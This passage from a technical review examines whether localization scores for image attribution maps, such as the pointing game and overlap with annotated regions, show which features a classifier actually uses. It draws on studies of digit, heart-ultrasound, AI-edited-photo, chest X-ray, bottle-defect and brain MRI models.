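The regions that survive longest count as the most important. The explainer tends to find odd patterns of replacement that fool the classifier unless some smoothing is applied. With too much smoothing, the map for one photograph of a dog shrank to a corner and peaked in front of the dog's nose. Sagemüller and Verdier attribute this to smoothing favoring shapes that run off the edge of the picture.

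The caption map and the dog map would both count as misses against a human-drawn box. But the caption map exposed something the classifier really depended on, while the dog map was probably an artifact of the explainer. Telling them apart requires evidence about the model, such as the change in its prediction when Lapuschkin and colleagues moved the caption.

### Does it help to count hits instead of overlap?

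Some evaluators have accepted part of this criticism. The 2026 report on Harrison.Rad, a radiology model, rejects IoU as a score for attention maps, which show how strongly a network draws on different parts of an image. But it still counts how often the maps hit the region a person annotated.

When hits are counted, a map can score a hit without covering the whole annotated area. This matters because a model may recognize a fracture from a short stretch of its edge. A hit rate is also easier to interpret than an IoU for a user who wants to know whether attention falls on the finding at all.

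Scoring hits instead of overlap relaxes how closely a map must match the annotation, but the annotation is still the standard, so the other mismatches remain. Suppose a model detects collapsed lungs by looking for the chest drain that doctors insert to treat them. A radiologist would annotate the collapsed lung, so a faithful map, which would peak on the drain, would count as a miss. Yet that map reveals that the model may fail on untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. The true map of the bat classifier also still counts as a miss.

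### Can plausibility indicate faithfulness?

Jin and colleagues also make a stronger claim. They argue that plausibility can't indicate transparency, meaning how well an explanation reveals the model's decision process, because a causal diagram shows the two to be independent once the explanation is given. Faithfulness, their measure of transparency, depends on the explanation and on what the model did. Plausibility depends on the explanation and on what people expect. With $E$ for the explanation, $F$ now standing for faithfulness and $P$ for plausibility, the claim is

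$$\Pr(P,F\mid E)=\Pr(P\mid E)\,\Pr(F\mid E)$$

Even if this is true, plausibility and faithfulness may still be related across different explanations. Across a whole school, children with bigger feet read better because foot size and reading ability both increase with age, even though the two may be unrelated among children of the same age. In the diagram, the explanation plays the role of age because it influences both plausibility and faithfulness.

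The standard formula for splitting up a covariance makes the gap visible:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(P,F)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(P,F\mid E)\big]+\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[P\mid E],\,\mathbb{E}[F\mid E]\big)$$

Independence given $E$ makes the first term zero. The second term measures whether the kinds of map that tend to be plausible also tend to be faithful, and it can be positive, negative or zero.

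Imagine a classifier that uses the object in 90% of photographs and the background in the other 10%. An explainer tosses a coin for each photograph and marks either the object or the background. Every object map is plausible, and 90% of them are faithful. No background map is plausible, and 10% of them are faithful. Within either group plausibility never varies, so it can't be correlated with faithfulness there. Across both groups, a plausible map is nine times as likely to be faithful as an implausible one, and the covariance is

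$$\tfrac14\,(1-0)(0.9-0.1)=0.2$$

Researchers who compare explainers are in the second situation, because each explainer produces its own maps.

Another difficulty with the independence claim is that it requires that, once the map is fixed, nothing else connects what people expect with what the model does, but both depend on the photograph. For example, the same map, a bright patch in the middle, could be applied to many pictures of dogs. The patch is plausible when the dog is in the middle. If the classifier uses the dog, the patch is also faithful in those pictures, so plausibility and faithfulness tend to occur together even though the map never changes. An annotator who knows nothing about the model can still agree with it often, just as two thermometers in one room tend to agree.

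Plausibility can therefore be evidence of faithfulness, but how good the evidence is depends on how often the classifier uses the object, which the person reading the map usually doesn't know. If the classifier in the coin example used the object in only 10% of photographs, the covariance would be −0.2 and the plausible maps would be the ones to distrust. The explainer would still ignore the classifier and be right half the time.

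This weakens the theoretical claim more than the practical advice. Anyone relying on plausibility must already know how often the model uses the object, which is one of the things people want to learn from an explanation.

### The case for using the box anyway

The usual defence of localization scores rests on the assumption that a classifier that is accurate on varied photographs probably relies on the objects much of the time, so a good explainer should usually find them. Sagemüller and Verdier accept a version of this argument. They consider it reasonable to expect a useful explainer to do about as well in the pointing game as existing ones, and they take the high scores of existing methods as a sign that classifiers base their decisions largely on confined features of the real objects.

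That inference is partly circular. High scores show that the maps find objects, but the maps must be faithful for those scores to show that the classifier used the objects. A network can contain information about where an object is without its class score depending much on that information. High accuracy doesn't prove that the classifier used the objects either, because the horse classifier did well on photographs from a collection where many horse pictures had the caption. The assumption is more secure if the classifier also does well on pictures from other sources, without such captions.

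A simple bound shows how far the defence goes when the assumption is right. Let $q$ be the share of images in which the region most important to the classifier lies on the object, and $h$ the share in which the map's highest point does. Whenever one is on the object and the other isn't, the map's peak is wrong. The share of wrong peaks is therefore at least the difference between the two:

$$\text{share of wrong peaks}\;\ge\;|h-q|$$

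Suppose $q$ is 90%. An explainer with a pointing score of 30% must be wrong on at least 60% of the images, so a method that rarely finds objects deserves suspicion. An explainer with a perfect score must be wrong on at least the 10% of images where the classifier relied on something else. An explainer with a score of 90% need not be wrong on any image, but it could still be pointing to the object in some images where the classifier relied on something else, or marking the wrong part of the object. A higher pointing score counts in an explainer's favor only up to $q$, and we can't determine $q$ from ordinary photograph collections.

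Sagemüller and Verdier encountered this problem in their own results. They compared their best-scoring version with Grad-CAM and with a guess at the center of the image, using the first 1000 images of each collection. The table gives the percentage of hits on all objects.

| | PASCAL VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Center guess | 70.9 | 26.0 |
| Ablation paths | 84.3 | 49.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 90.5 | 57.1 |

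Their method beat the center guess but scored lower than Grad-CAM. They list several possible reasons, including limits of the approach and unstable optimization, but also question whether the lower score is "even a deficiency at all". They suggest that, since their method is faithful by construction, its extra misses could reflect greater sensitivity to odd behavior in the classifier.

That reading is possible, but the pointing game can't confirm it. The claim of faithfulness by construction is also too strong. The same paper acknowledges that a partly replaced image can keep its class for reasons unrelated to the original prediction, and that this can't be ruled out with a black-box model. So the extra misses could come from the classifier or from flaws in the explainer.

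A more modest, practical defence of localization scores is that they at least cover many images under a fixed rule. Researchers often illustrate a new explainer with a few attractive examples, which they may have picked because they look good. Sagemüller and Verdier use a localization score to compare settings of their method, and describe the best-scoring settings as a reasonable starting point that is not necessarily best for attribution.

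Their experiments also show why the caution is needed. In a trial on 100 images, one version of the method scored 52.4% on PASCAL VOC, and 76.4% after they dimmed the edges of the finished maps. Their reason was good, since smoothing had been pushing the peaks towards the edges. But dimming the edges would raise the score of any explainer that sometimes peaks there, because photographers seldom put their subject at the edge. It would also weaken a map that had correctly marked a caption in the corner.

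Another argument for the box is that people have to understand an explanation, and they understand familiar features most easily. Jin and colleagues agree that marking features a person would choose can make a map understandable, but deny that it is necessary. They give the example of a classifier that distinguishes bees from flies. If the map marks an unexpected part of the insect, the viewer can't tell which feature is meant or why it points to a bee. A short text describing the feature can make the explanation clear without changing the marked region. The example isn't an experiment, but it illustrates how adding information can sometimes make an unfamiliar map clearer. Moving the map onto a familiar feature would also make it easier to read, but it would misreport what the classifier used.

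## Do localization scores track what the model uses?

Checking a localization score against the model requires also measuring how much the model depends on the annotated region. For the invented bat classifier, the weights showed this dependence. For a real model, researchers either choose one simple enough that they can read its weights in the same way, or change the annotated region and record what happens to the prediction.

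### A corner that adds to every score

In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Yipei Wang and Xiaoqian Wang trained a simple model on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The model's score for each digit is a weighted sum of the pixels, so a pixel's true contribution is its weight times its value. They also automatically drew a box around each digit, enclosing all the pixels that weren't black. The pixel with the largest contribution was inside the box every time, so the pointing-game score was 100%.

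They then changed the weight of the top left pixel for all ten digits, so that this pixel contributed more than any other to every score. (For this to work, the images must be scaled so that a black pixel isn't zero.) The pointing-game score fell to 0%, while accuracy stayed at exactly 79.51%. Accuracy couldn't change, because the corner raises all ten scores by the same amount $b$, and that amount cancels out of the probabilities:

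$$\frac{\exp(S_c+b)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j+b)}=\frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j)}$$

Both maps are exact accounts of how the scores add up, so the fall from 100% to 0% doesn't reflect any loss of faithfulness.

The same equation shows a weakness in the experiment. The corner contributes most to the score for "7", but nothing to the choice of "7" over "1". Someone who asks why the model chose "7" could reasonably want a map that leaves the corner out, and the pointing game would score that map higher. The caption in the horse photographs is a better example of reliance, because removing it changed the classifier's answer.

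In the same study, Wang and Wang also tested an image classifier with random, untrained weights on photographs. It got 0.1% of ImageNet images right. They then altered each image very slightly to raise the score of the correct class, and the same network got 99.96% right. Its Grad-CAM maps still resembled those of an untrained network and didn't pick out the objects as a trained network's maps do. This would lower Grad-CAM's localization score, although there is no particular reason to expect a network with random weights to use the object. Wang and Wang show example maps for this case but no localization scores.

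### Two models that estimate how well a heart pumps

Heart ultrasound provides a more realistic test. Ejection fraction is the share of its blood that the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, pushes out with each beat. If $V_{ED}$ is the chamber's volume when it is fullest and $V_{ES}$ its volume when it is emptiest, then

$$\mathrm{EF}=1-\frac{V_{ES}}{V_{ED}}$$

A ventricle that holds 120 ml when full and 48 ml after contracting has an ejection fraction of 60%. EchoNet-Dynamic, a public collection of 10,030 ultrasound videos from Stanford University Hospital, includes an expert's tracings of the ventricle in two frames of each video, one when it is full and one after it has contracted.

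An accurate model may not depend on the ventricle in the way a cardiologist does, even though the ventricle defines the quantity being estimated. *The segmentation ceiling* (Farhadi Khouzani, La Plante and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of guiding a model towards the ventricle, including adding a mask of it to the input, and none improved on the video alone. The program that drew the masks misjudged the ventricle's area by about 14% per frame. The paper calculates that an error of that size shifts the ejection fraction by about 5.4 percentage points, more than the model's own average error of 4.1. These results show that outlining the ventricle well is a different ability from estimating ejection fraction. They don't show that the model ignored the ventricle, because it may already have extracted the relevant information from the video.

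In *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, Han and Kim (2026) measured both overlap and dependence. They trained two models on the task, a convolutional network for video called R(2+1)D and a transformer called VideoMAE, which divides the video into patches and combines information across them. R(2+1)D was more accurate, with an average error of 4.69 on the validation videos compared with 6.82 for VideoMAE.

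For each model, they produced attribution maps on a 7-by-7 grid and kept the highest values. The overlap is the share of those values that falls inside the traced ventricle.

#### What would a random map score?

Like the energy-based pointing game, overlap has a chance level, which researchers usually take to be the ventricle's share of the frame. Han and Kim object that this is right only for maps with no spatial structure, and that a network's grid gives every map some structure. They therefore generated random maps for each video, thresholded and scored them in the same way, and averaged the results. The chance level was 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for a separate collection of children's videos.

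Measuring chance with random maps takes little computation and catches errors that a calculation can miss, such as a difference between the area of the tracing and the area of the grid cells that represent it. Han and Kim don't report the area ratios, so it is unclear how much the measurement matters here. If random maps choose every cell equally often, the expected overlap is the ventricle's share of the 49 cells, and 0.164 corresponds to about eight cells. Han and Kim say the value is lower in children because a child's ventricle covers less of the grid, which an area ratio would also reflect.

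#### Replacing the ventricle

To measure dependence, Han and Kim removed the ventricle from the video and recorded how much the estimate changed. In all 32 frames of the clip, they filled the ventricle's cells with pixels drawn at random from elsewhere in the ultrasound image, which destroys the structure but keeps a realistic mix of brightness. They didn't paint it black because that would have added a conspicuous shape.

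Any replacement disturbs the model somewhat, so they did the same to a control region with the same number of cells, outside both the ventricle and the area that the map highlighted. A case's dependence on the ventricle is the difference between the two effects:

$$u=\big|\mathrm{EF}_{\text{ventricle replaced}}-\mathrm{EF}_{0}\big|-\big|\mathrm{EF}_{\text{control replaced}}-\mathrm{EF}_{0}\big|$$

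where $\mathrm{EF}_0$ is the estimate for the untouched video. If replacing the ventricle moves the estimate by 6 points and replacing the control region moves it by 1, then $u$ is 5.

Because the filling is random, a second attempt on the same video gives a slightly different $u$. They therefore ran two independent batches, $A$ and $B$, of three attempts per case, and computed a reliability:

$$\lambda=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{\mathrm{Var}\big(\tfrac{A+B}{2}\big)}$$

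It equals 1 if both batches give every case the same value, and 0 if they are unrelated. The results ranged from 0.90 to 0.98, so randomness in the filling explains little of the variation between cases.

| | VideoMAE, adults | R(2+1)D, adults | R(2+1)D, children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, as a multiple of measured chance | 3.55 | 4.20 | 4.71 |
| Effect of replacing the ventricle, as a multiple of the control | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
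| Cases where neither the ventricle nor the highlighted region moved the estimate | 62% | 13% | 17% |
| Overlap in those cases, as a multiple of chance | 3.39 | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| How well overlap picks out dependent cases (AUC) | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

R(2+1)D scored only 18% higher than the other adult model on overlap. In the replacement test, it depended on the ventricle three times as strongly as the other model did, relative to the control. Han and Kim conclude that overlap ranks the models correctly but badly understates the gap between them.

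That comparison of 18% with a factor of three is weaker than it appears, because the two ratios have different ranges. Overlap can't exceed 100%, so its ratio to the adult chance level can't exceed about 6.1, while the ratio for dependence has no upper limit. There is no reason to expect the two ratios to grow in proportion.

The individual cases are better evidence. In 62% of the VideoMAE cases, replacing either the ventricle or the highlighted region had no more effect than the control. The exact percentage depends on the cut-off for counting an effect. The maps for those cases still overlapped the ventricle at 3.39 times chance, slightly below the model's overall average of 3.55. A doctor who saw such a map would conclude that the model had used the ventricle, even though replacing it made no appreciable difference.

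The map might instead have correctly marked something important outside the tracing. Han and Kim tested this by replacing only the highlighted cells outside the ventricle. The estimate depended on those cells but not on the ventricle in 20 of 600 VideoMAE cases (3.3%) and 60 of 1,255 R(2+1)D cases (4.8%). Overly narrow tracings therefore explain few of the mismatches.

#### Can overlap pick out the dependent cases?

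The last row of the table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which here measures how well overlap separates the cases in which the model depended strongly on the ventricle from the rest. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen dependent case has a higher overlap than a randomly chosen case from the rest. Perfect separation gives 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. For example, if three dependent cases have overlaps of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and two other cases have 0.6 and 0.4, the dependent case has the higher overlap in three of the six possible pairs. The AUC is then 0.5, so overlap separates these groups no better than chance.

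VideoMAE's AUC of 0.52 is close to the 0.5 expected by chance. For R(2+1)D the AUC was 0.67, so overlap carried some information, but it would still put about one pair in three in the wrong order. Moving the boundary between the groups made little difference. Han and Kim recommend that researchers report this AUC alongside overlap, partly because it varied only an eighth as much as overlap across three training runs of VideoMAE. That stability is a weak reason to report it, since an AUC would also stay near 0.5 in every run if overlap had nothing to do with dependence.

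#### Two frames or thirty-two

The replacement test can also mislead if it replaces the ventricle only in the two frames that an expert traced. When Han and Kim did this on VideoMAE, the estimate moved by 1.7 percentage points for the ventricle and 1.8 for the control, and in 95% of cases nothing had an effect. Those results alone would suggest that the model doesn't use the ventricle, but replacing it in every frame doubled the effect relative to the control and reduced the share of cases with no effect to 62%.

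Their explanation is that the model can still get what it needs from the 30 untouched frames. The attribution maps are consistent with this, since they gave the two traced frames almost exactly the share of importance they would have if it were spread evenly over the clip. So if removing one piece of evidence has little effect, that doesn't show the model ignored it, because the same evidence may be available elsewhere.

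This also limits what the full replacement can show. Han and Kim acknowledge that a model could get equivalent information from the heart muscle around the ventricle, in which case the test would wrongly count it as not using the ventricle. This may account for some of the 62%. The ventricle is also dark, so filling it with pixels from outside probably brightens it more than it would a typical control region. Part of the measured dependence could be a reaction to that change.

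#### How far do the results reach?

The most serious problem with the comparison between models is that each had its own explainer. Han and Kim explained R(2+1)D with Grad-CAM and VideoMAE with Chefer relevance, which combines the transformer's attention weights with gradients. The differences in overlap and in AUC (0.52 versus 0.67) could therefore come from the explainers, the models or both. The finding that R(2+1)D depends more on the ventricle is safer because measuring that dependence doesn't require an explainer. Comparing cases within one model is also safer because they all share the same explainer.

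The 18% figure is also uncertain. Han and Kim report raw overlaps between 0.46 and 0.52 for the three VideoMAE runs, and dividing those by the chance level of 0.164 gives 2.8 to 3.2 rather than 3.55. They may have averaged the ratios case by case, but they don't explain the difference.

Overlap ranked the two adult models correctly, but with only two models, a score unrelated to dependence would get the order right half the time. R(2+1)D had a higher overlap on the children's videos than on the adults' videos, but it depended less on the ventricle. Han and Kim point out that overlap alone would make the model look better grounded on children.

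### Heatmaps for photographs edited by AI

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, studied models that detect AI-generated photographs in online product reviews. They asked whether a map could serve as evidence when a seller or buyer disputes the detector's verdict. For part of the study, they used 368 real photographs in which an AI tool had altered one region. The annotation is the region assigned to the tool, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about what matters in the picture. It is still imprecise, because with one of the three tools, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the assigned region.

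Explanations of an AI-image detector are hard to evaluate with localization scores because the evidence of AI generation can be spread across the whole image. An early version of the detector scored 0.9999 out of 1 on photographs it hadn't trained on. The score fell to 0.7254 when the researchers saved the generated images in the same file format as the real ones. The detector had mostly been telling file formats apart, which no box drawn on the image could represent.

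They later compared maps from 15 explainers with three controls that don't use the detector: random noise, a blob in the center, and the outlines of whatever is in the photograph. To measure dependence, they blurred each image region by region, in the map's order of importance, and recorded the average drop in the detector's score. An explainer passed if blurring by its maps lowered the score reliably more than blurring by the random map.

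The result depended on the detector. One detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no explainer passed the test on those photographs. The detector's output was almost constant, so there was little for any map to explain. With a better detector, 12 of the 15 explainers passed the test on 200 edited photographs, and eight passed it on 60 fully generated ones. The three that failed on edited photographs were Grad-CAM and two closely related methods. The negative result therefore applies to the first detector, not to attribution maps in general.

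The localization score was nearly the same for both detectors. Kuturin and colleagues ran one of their own explainers on both, using all 368 edited photographs, and scored its maps by average precision, which is high when a map ranks the pixels in the assigned region above the others. The weaker detector recognized 19 of the edits and the better one 142, but their average precision scores were 0.471 and 0.486, a difference well within the margin of error. The explainer builds its maps from patches that follow the outlines of objects, which probably helps it find an edited object even when the detector barely responds to it.

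The controls matched the best explainers on localization. In the 200-photograph comparison, the center blob had an average precision of 0.462, close to the best explainer's 0.466. The outline map had the highest score in the pointing game, 65%, excluding one explainer that produced usable maps for only five photographs. Neither control passed the blurring test. Occlusion, which blurs one patch at a time and records the change, had one of the largest advantages in the blurring test but an average precision of only 0.256.

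Kuturin and colleagues make only cautious claims for the explainers that passed. The test replaced image regions only by blurring them, which may favor explainers that also work by blurring. On the weaker detector, filling regions with an average color instead reversed the apparent advantage of three explainers, although none of those results differed reliably from zero. Even the better detector missed 125 of the 200 edited photographs.

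### Chest X-rays, where nobody measured dependence

The largest comparison with doctors measured only localization. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested seven explainers, including Grad-CAM, LRP and occlusion, on networks that recognize ten kinds of finding in chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined the findings in 668 X-rays as the reference. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings so that the explainers' maps could be compared with human performance. The researchers also released CheXlocalize, a public set of 234 X-rays with 643 expert outlines.

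All seven explainers located the findings significantly worse than the radiologists did. Grad-CAM was generally the best of them, and the table compares it with the radiologists.

| | IoU | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference from the radiologists | 24.0% lower | 29.4% lower |
| Difference for lung lesions | 76.2% lower | 65.9% lower |
| Findings with a significantly lower score | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
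| Findings with a significantly higher score | 2 of 10 | None |

The gap was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. As the researchers suggest, Grad-CAM's low resolution could explain much of this. Its grid had 14 by 14 positions, and the X-rays were usually about 2000 pixels on each side, so each position covered a square roughly 140 pixels wide. Such a grid can't accurately outline a thin tube or a small lesion, whatever the network used to detect it.

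Good classification didn't guarantee good localization. For support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the network's AUC was 0.969, meaning it almost always gave a higher score to an X-ray with a device than to one without. Yet the highest point of the Grad-CAM map landed on a device only 35.5% of the time. The network may have recognized devices by something else in the image, or Grad-CAM may have failed to mark what the network used.

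The study can't distinguish these possibilities. In an earlier version of the abstract, the researchers wrote that it is difficult to know whether the model or the saliency method is to blame for poor localization. In the published abstract, they conclude only that limitations of saliency methods "must be addressed before we can rely on them". *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, a Harvard Medical School news article, goes further and says the study quantified the methods' validity. That is fair if a map is meant to show a doctor where the finding is, but the study didn't measure how well the maps explain the network's answer.

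### Where the four studies agree and differ

In the digit, heart and photograph studies, localization scores did not reliably track what the model used. The digit experiment shows that a perfectly faithful map can score zero. In the heart and photograph studies, maps score well even though the prediction hardly depends on the region they mark. The X-ray study did not measure dependence, so it can't confirm or contradict either finding.

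Localization scores can still be informative. In the heart study, overlap did not identify the cases in which VideoMAE depended on the annotated region, and it did so only weakly for R(2+1)D. The photograph study compares many explainers on a single detector, and there the scores do better. Kuturin and colleagues write that faithfulness doesn't follow the localization rankings. But in their published averages, explainers that found the edits tended to be the ones whose highlighted regions mattered to the detector. Across the 14 explainers that returned usable maps for nearly all of the 200 edited photographs, the rank correlation with the blurring test is about 0.65 for average precision and about 0.73 for the pointing game. (A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.)

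Adding the center blob and the outline map lowers both correlations to about 0.4, because these two controls locate edits well without using the detector. The figures are rough because there are only 14 explainers, several of them closely related. They suggest that a localization score can help rank explainers already known to respond to the model, but a high score doesn't show that an explainer responds to the model.

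## Does a localization score grade the model or the explainer?

A classifier and an explainer produce an attribution map together, so a localization score measures the two together. In *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization*, Rezvani Boroujeni, Saraf and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell defective glass bottles from good ones, then compared Grad-CAM maps and mean activation maps with masks of the defects. A mean activation map averages the feature maps of the last convolutional layer without regard to class. Their score, an AUC, measures how well a map's values separate defect pixels from the rest, with 0.5 as chance.

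With Grad-CAM as the explainer, the networks ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-T scored 0.543 and 0.877. Because the explainer was the same, that gap reflects the networks and how well Grad-CAM suits each of them. On a third network, EfficientNetB0, the mean activation map scored 0.552 and Grad-CAM scored 0.749, and this gap comes from the explainers. If both the network and the explainer differ, as in Han and Kim's comparison of two heart models, the scores don't show how much each contributed.

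A score can even be independent of the model, as with the center blob and the outline map in the study of edited photographs. But because two explainers can score very differently on the same network, it is too strong to say that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable evaluates only the model's accuracy, a view that *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* reports.

Jin and colleagues compare an explainer to a telescope, which reveals distant objects but doesn't create them. A higher localization score means something different in each of the three cases they distinguish: training changes only the model, training changes both the model and the explainer, or the model stays fixed while someone adjusts or selects the explainer.

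### Only the model changes

Many explainers, including Grad-CAM, are fixed procedures, so if an engineer adds the explanation's agreement with an annotation to the training objective, training can change only the classifier. Jin and colleagues accept this as a legitimate aim, because a model that learns to use sensible features may make fewer errors. They object only to crediting the explainer with the improvement. Training the horse classifier to rely on the horse instead of the caption would be a real repair to the classifier.

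One early method comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez's *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). As Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues describe it, the method penalizes input gradients outside the annotated region. A penalty of this kind has the form

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}+\lambda\sum_{d\notin B}\left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_d}\right)^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong classifications, $B$ is the annotated region, $S$ is the model's score and $\lambda$ sets how much the gradients count. For the invented bat classifier, with only the bat annotated, the hitter and the glove add $\lambda(3^2+2^2)=13\lambda$. Training can reduce this by lowering their two weights, as long as classification doesn't suffer more than the penalty saves. Because that score is a plain sum, smaller gradients mean less reliance.

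Saturation can bring a deep network's gradient and the penalty close to zero. A network could in principle satisfy the penalty this way, and its gradient maps would then score better on localization even though the network still relies on the same things.

Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues supervised activations instead, partly because penalizing gradients requires derivatives of derivatives, which can make training unstable. They used 209 photographs of good bottles and 63 of defective ones with masks. In half of the experiments they added 60 artificial images of defective bottles, which had no masks. Their training objective was

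$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}+\lambda(t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}$$

For a defective bottle with a mask $M$ and a mean activation map $\hat A$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the attention term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}=\mathrm{MSE}(\hat A,M)+0.5\,\big(1-\cos(\hat A,M)\big)$$

The first part is the average squared difference between the map and the mask. The second compares their patterns regardless of overall brightness. For a good bottle, the term is 0.3 times the map's average value, which discourages activation anywhere. For an artificial image, it is zero. The weight $\lambda(t)$ stays at zero for the first five passes through the data, while only the final layer is being trained, and then rises to 0.5 over the next three.

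They trained four convolutional networks with and without the attention term, five times each, and tested them on images not used for the weight updates. The table gives the average localization score without and then with the term. An asterisk marks a change with a p-value below 0.05.

| Network | Artificial images added | Mean activation map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 | No | 0.552 → 0.582 | 0.749 → 0.753 |
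| EfficientNetB0 | Yes | 0.531 → 0.627* | 0.752 → 0.772 |
| MobileNetV2 | No | 0.563 → 0.585* | 0.623 → 0.623 |
| MobileNetV2 | Yes | 0.562 → 0.588 | 0.696 → 0.703 |
| ResNet50 | No | 0.464 → 0.550* | 0.543 → 0.579* |
| ResNet50 | Yes | 0.454 → 0.509* | 0.485 → 0.537* |
| ConvNeXt-T | No | 0.680 → 0.645 | 0.877 → 0.877 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Yes | 0.629 → 0.503 | 0.680 → 0.661 |

The mean activation map, which the training had targeted directly, improved significantly in four of the eight settings. Grad-CAM, the standard explainer, improved significantly only for ResNet50. Even that result is tentative, because the two p-values were 0.044 and 0.024, and a Bonferroni correction for eight tests would lower the threshold to 0.006. Each training run also left only 9 to 12 defective photographs for the localization test.

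ResNet50 was the worst classifier of the four networks. Its Grad-CAM maps had moved towards the defects, but with the attention term it still recognized only 47% of the defective test images after training on photographs alone, and 13% after training on both photographs and artificial images. The attention term did not significantly affect classification for any network.

The mean activation map can improve without any change in how the network classifies, because it counts every feature map equally, including those that hardly affect the class score. Suppose a network has two feature maps. One has a value of 4 at the bottle's rim and a weight of 2 for "defective". The other is blank and has a weight of 0. After more training, the second map has a value of 8 at a crack, but its weight is still 0. The mean map now has a 4 at the crack and a 2 at the rim, so its peak has moved to the defect.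 The class score is still 8, and all of it still comes from the rim. A CAM map, which includes the weights, would show no change. We can't determine from localization and classification scores alone whether something like this happened in the trained networks.

A factory that only needs to know where the defects are would do better with PatchCore, which stores patches of good bottles and flags anything unlike them. It had a localization score of 0.983 in the same study, although it doesn't explain any of the classifiers.

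Jin and colleagues add that when a model is trained on annotations, the gain in plausibility has to come from the model learning better. If maps become plausible faster than predictions become correct, more of the wrong predictions will have convincing maps. The bottle results are a warning by that standard, since localization improved and classification did not. But the condition is hard to apply, because plausibility and correctness have no common unit and accuracy on familiar images can fail to show the benefit. A horse classifier that stopped using the caption might do no better on the original collection, or even worse, yet do much better on photographs without captions.

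### Both the model and the explainer change

Some explainers have their own parameters to train, such as those of a second network that produces the maps. Dabkowski and Gal trained such a network without changing the classifier. If training adjusts both the classifier and the explainer to match annotations, a higher score may mean that the classifier uses the object more, that the explainer has learned what annotators tend to mark, or both.

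Comparing all four combinations of old and new can help to separate the two effects. In this invented example, the entries are pointing-game scores.

| | Old explainer | New explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 40% | 58% |
| New classifier | 44% | 62% |

The score rose from 40% to 62%. The new classifier accounts for 4 points of that and the new explainer for 18, whichever is replaced first. Real results are unlikely to add up so neatly. A trained explainer adapts to its classifier, so the new explainer may do badly on the old classifier because it was trained with a different one. Applying a separate, fixed explainer such as occlusion to both classifiers avoids that problem, although its maps also need to be faithful.

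### Only the explainer changes

Most benchmarks of explainers keep the model fixed, so any difference in score comes from the explainers. The classifier and what it used to make its prediction are the same for every map, and a higher score shows only that a map agrees better with the annotation. Jin and colleagues point out that choosing the highest-scoring explainer is a way of optimizing for plausibility, even if nobody trains anything.

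They argue that this choice also increases misleading explanations, which are plausible explanations of wrong predictions. If $a$ is the model's accuracy and $\pi_w$ is the share of wrong predictions with a plausible map, then

$$\text{share of misleading explanations}=(1-a)\,\pi_w$$

Suppose a model is 90% accurate and an explainer's maps are plausible equally often for right and wrong predictions. If the maps are plausible 60% of the time, 6% of all predictions are wrong but have a plausible map, which makes the explanation misleading. Switching to an explainer whose maps are plausible 80% of the time raises that share to 8%.

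Jin and colleagues tested this with 16 explainers on networks that grade brain tumors from MRI scans. They trained five networks that differed only in their random starting weights, with an average accuracy of 89%, and explained each network's predictions for the same 74 scans. They measured an explanation's plausibility as the percentage of its important features that fell inside a human-drawn mask of the tumor. They counted an explanation as misleading if its plausibility was high, the network's probability for the correct label was low, and the gap between the two exceeded a threshold. Explainers with higher average plausibility tended to produce more misleading explanations, and the rank correlation between the two was high.

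Part of that correlation follows from the definition, because an explainer can't have many misleading explanations unless many of its maps are plausible. But an explainer can have many plausible maps and few misleading explanations if its maps are plausible mainly when the model is right. If a model were right 90% of the time, and the maps were plausible for 85% of right predictions and 30% of wrong ones, 79.5% of all maps would be plausible, but only 3% of predictions would have misleading explanations. The correlation suggests that the more plausible of the 16 explainers were generally not selective enough to do this. Related studies by the same group also found little selectivity. One found no statistical difference in plausibility between correct and incorrect predictions on two medical tasks, and another found correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the probability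 of the correct label.

The evidence is limited because only about 39 of the 370 predictions were wrong (89% accuracy), and many of those probably involve the same scans. The 16 explainers also differed in faithfulness, so the extra misleading explanations could come mostly from unfaithful methods. Jin and colleagues saw the same tendency among five explainers with similar, relatively high faithfulness, but consider five too few to draw a firm conclusion.

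#### Do the rankings carry over to another model?

A benchmark is useful mainly if an explainer that scores well on one model also scores well on others. Jin and colleagues compared the average plausibility of 12 explainers on the brain networks with their plausibility on five networks that classify knee lesions. The correlation was moderate, and they saw no obvious similarity in the rankings. They concluded that an explainer's plausibility may not generalize to other models or tasks.

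That conclusion is suitably cautious. With 12 explainers, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8. The model and the task also changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The explainers had significantly higher plausibility on the brain task. Jin and colleagues suggest this may be because the knee task is harder (the knee networks were only 70% accurate). Lesion size could also contribute, since a larger mask overlaps more of any map by chance.

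The bottle study provides a small counterexample. Grad-CAM scored higher than the mean activation map in all 16 combinations of network, training images and training method, so the order of those two explainers stayed the same across networks on a single task. But the size of Grad-CAM's advantage varied from about 0.03 to 0.23.

Jin and colleagues suspect that an explainer's faithfulness may not carry over to other models and tasks either, since it also depends on both the model and the explainer. If so, testing an explainer on one model would mainly validate it for that model and task.

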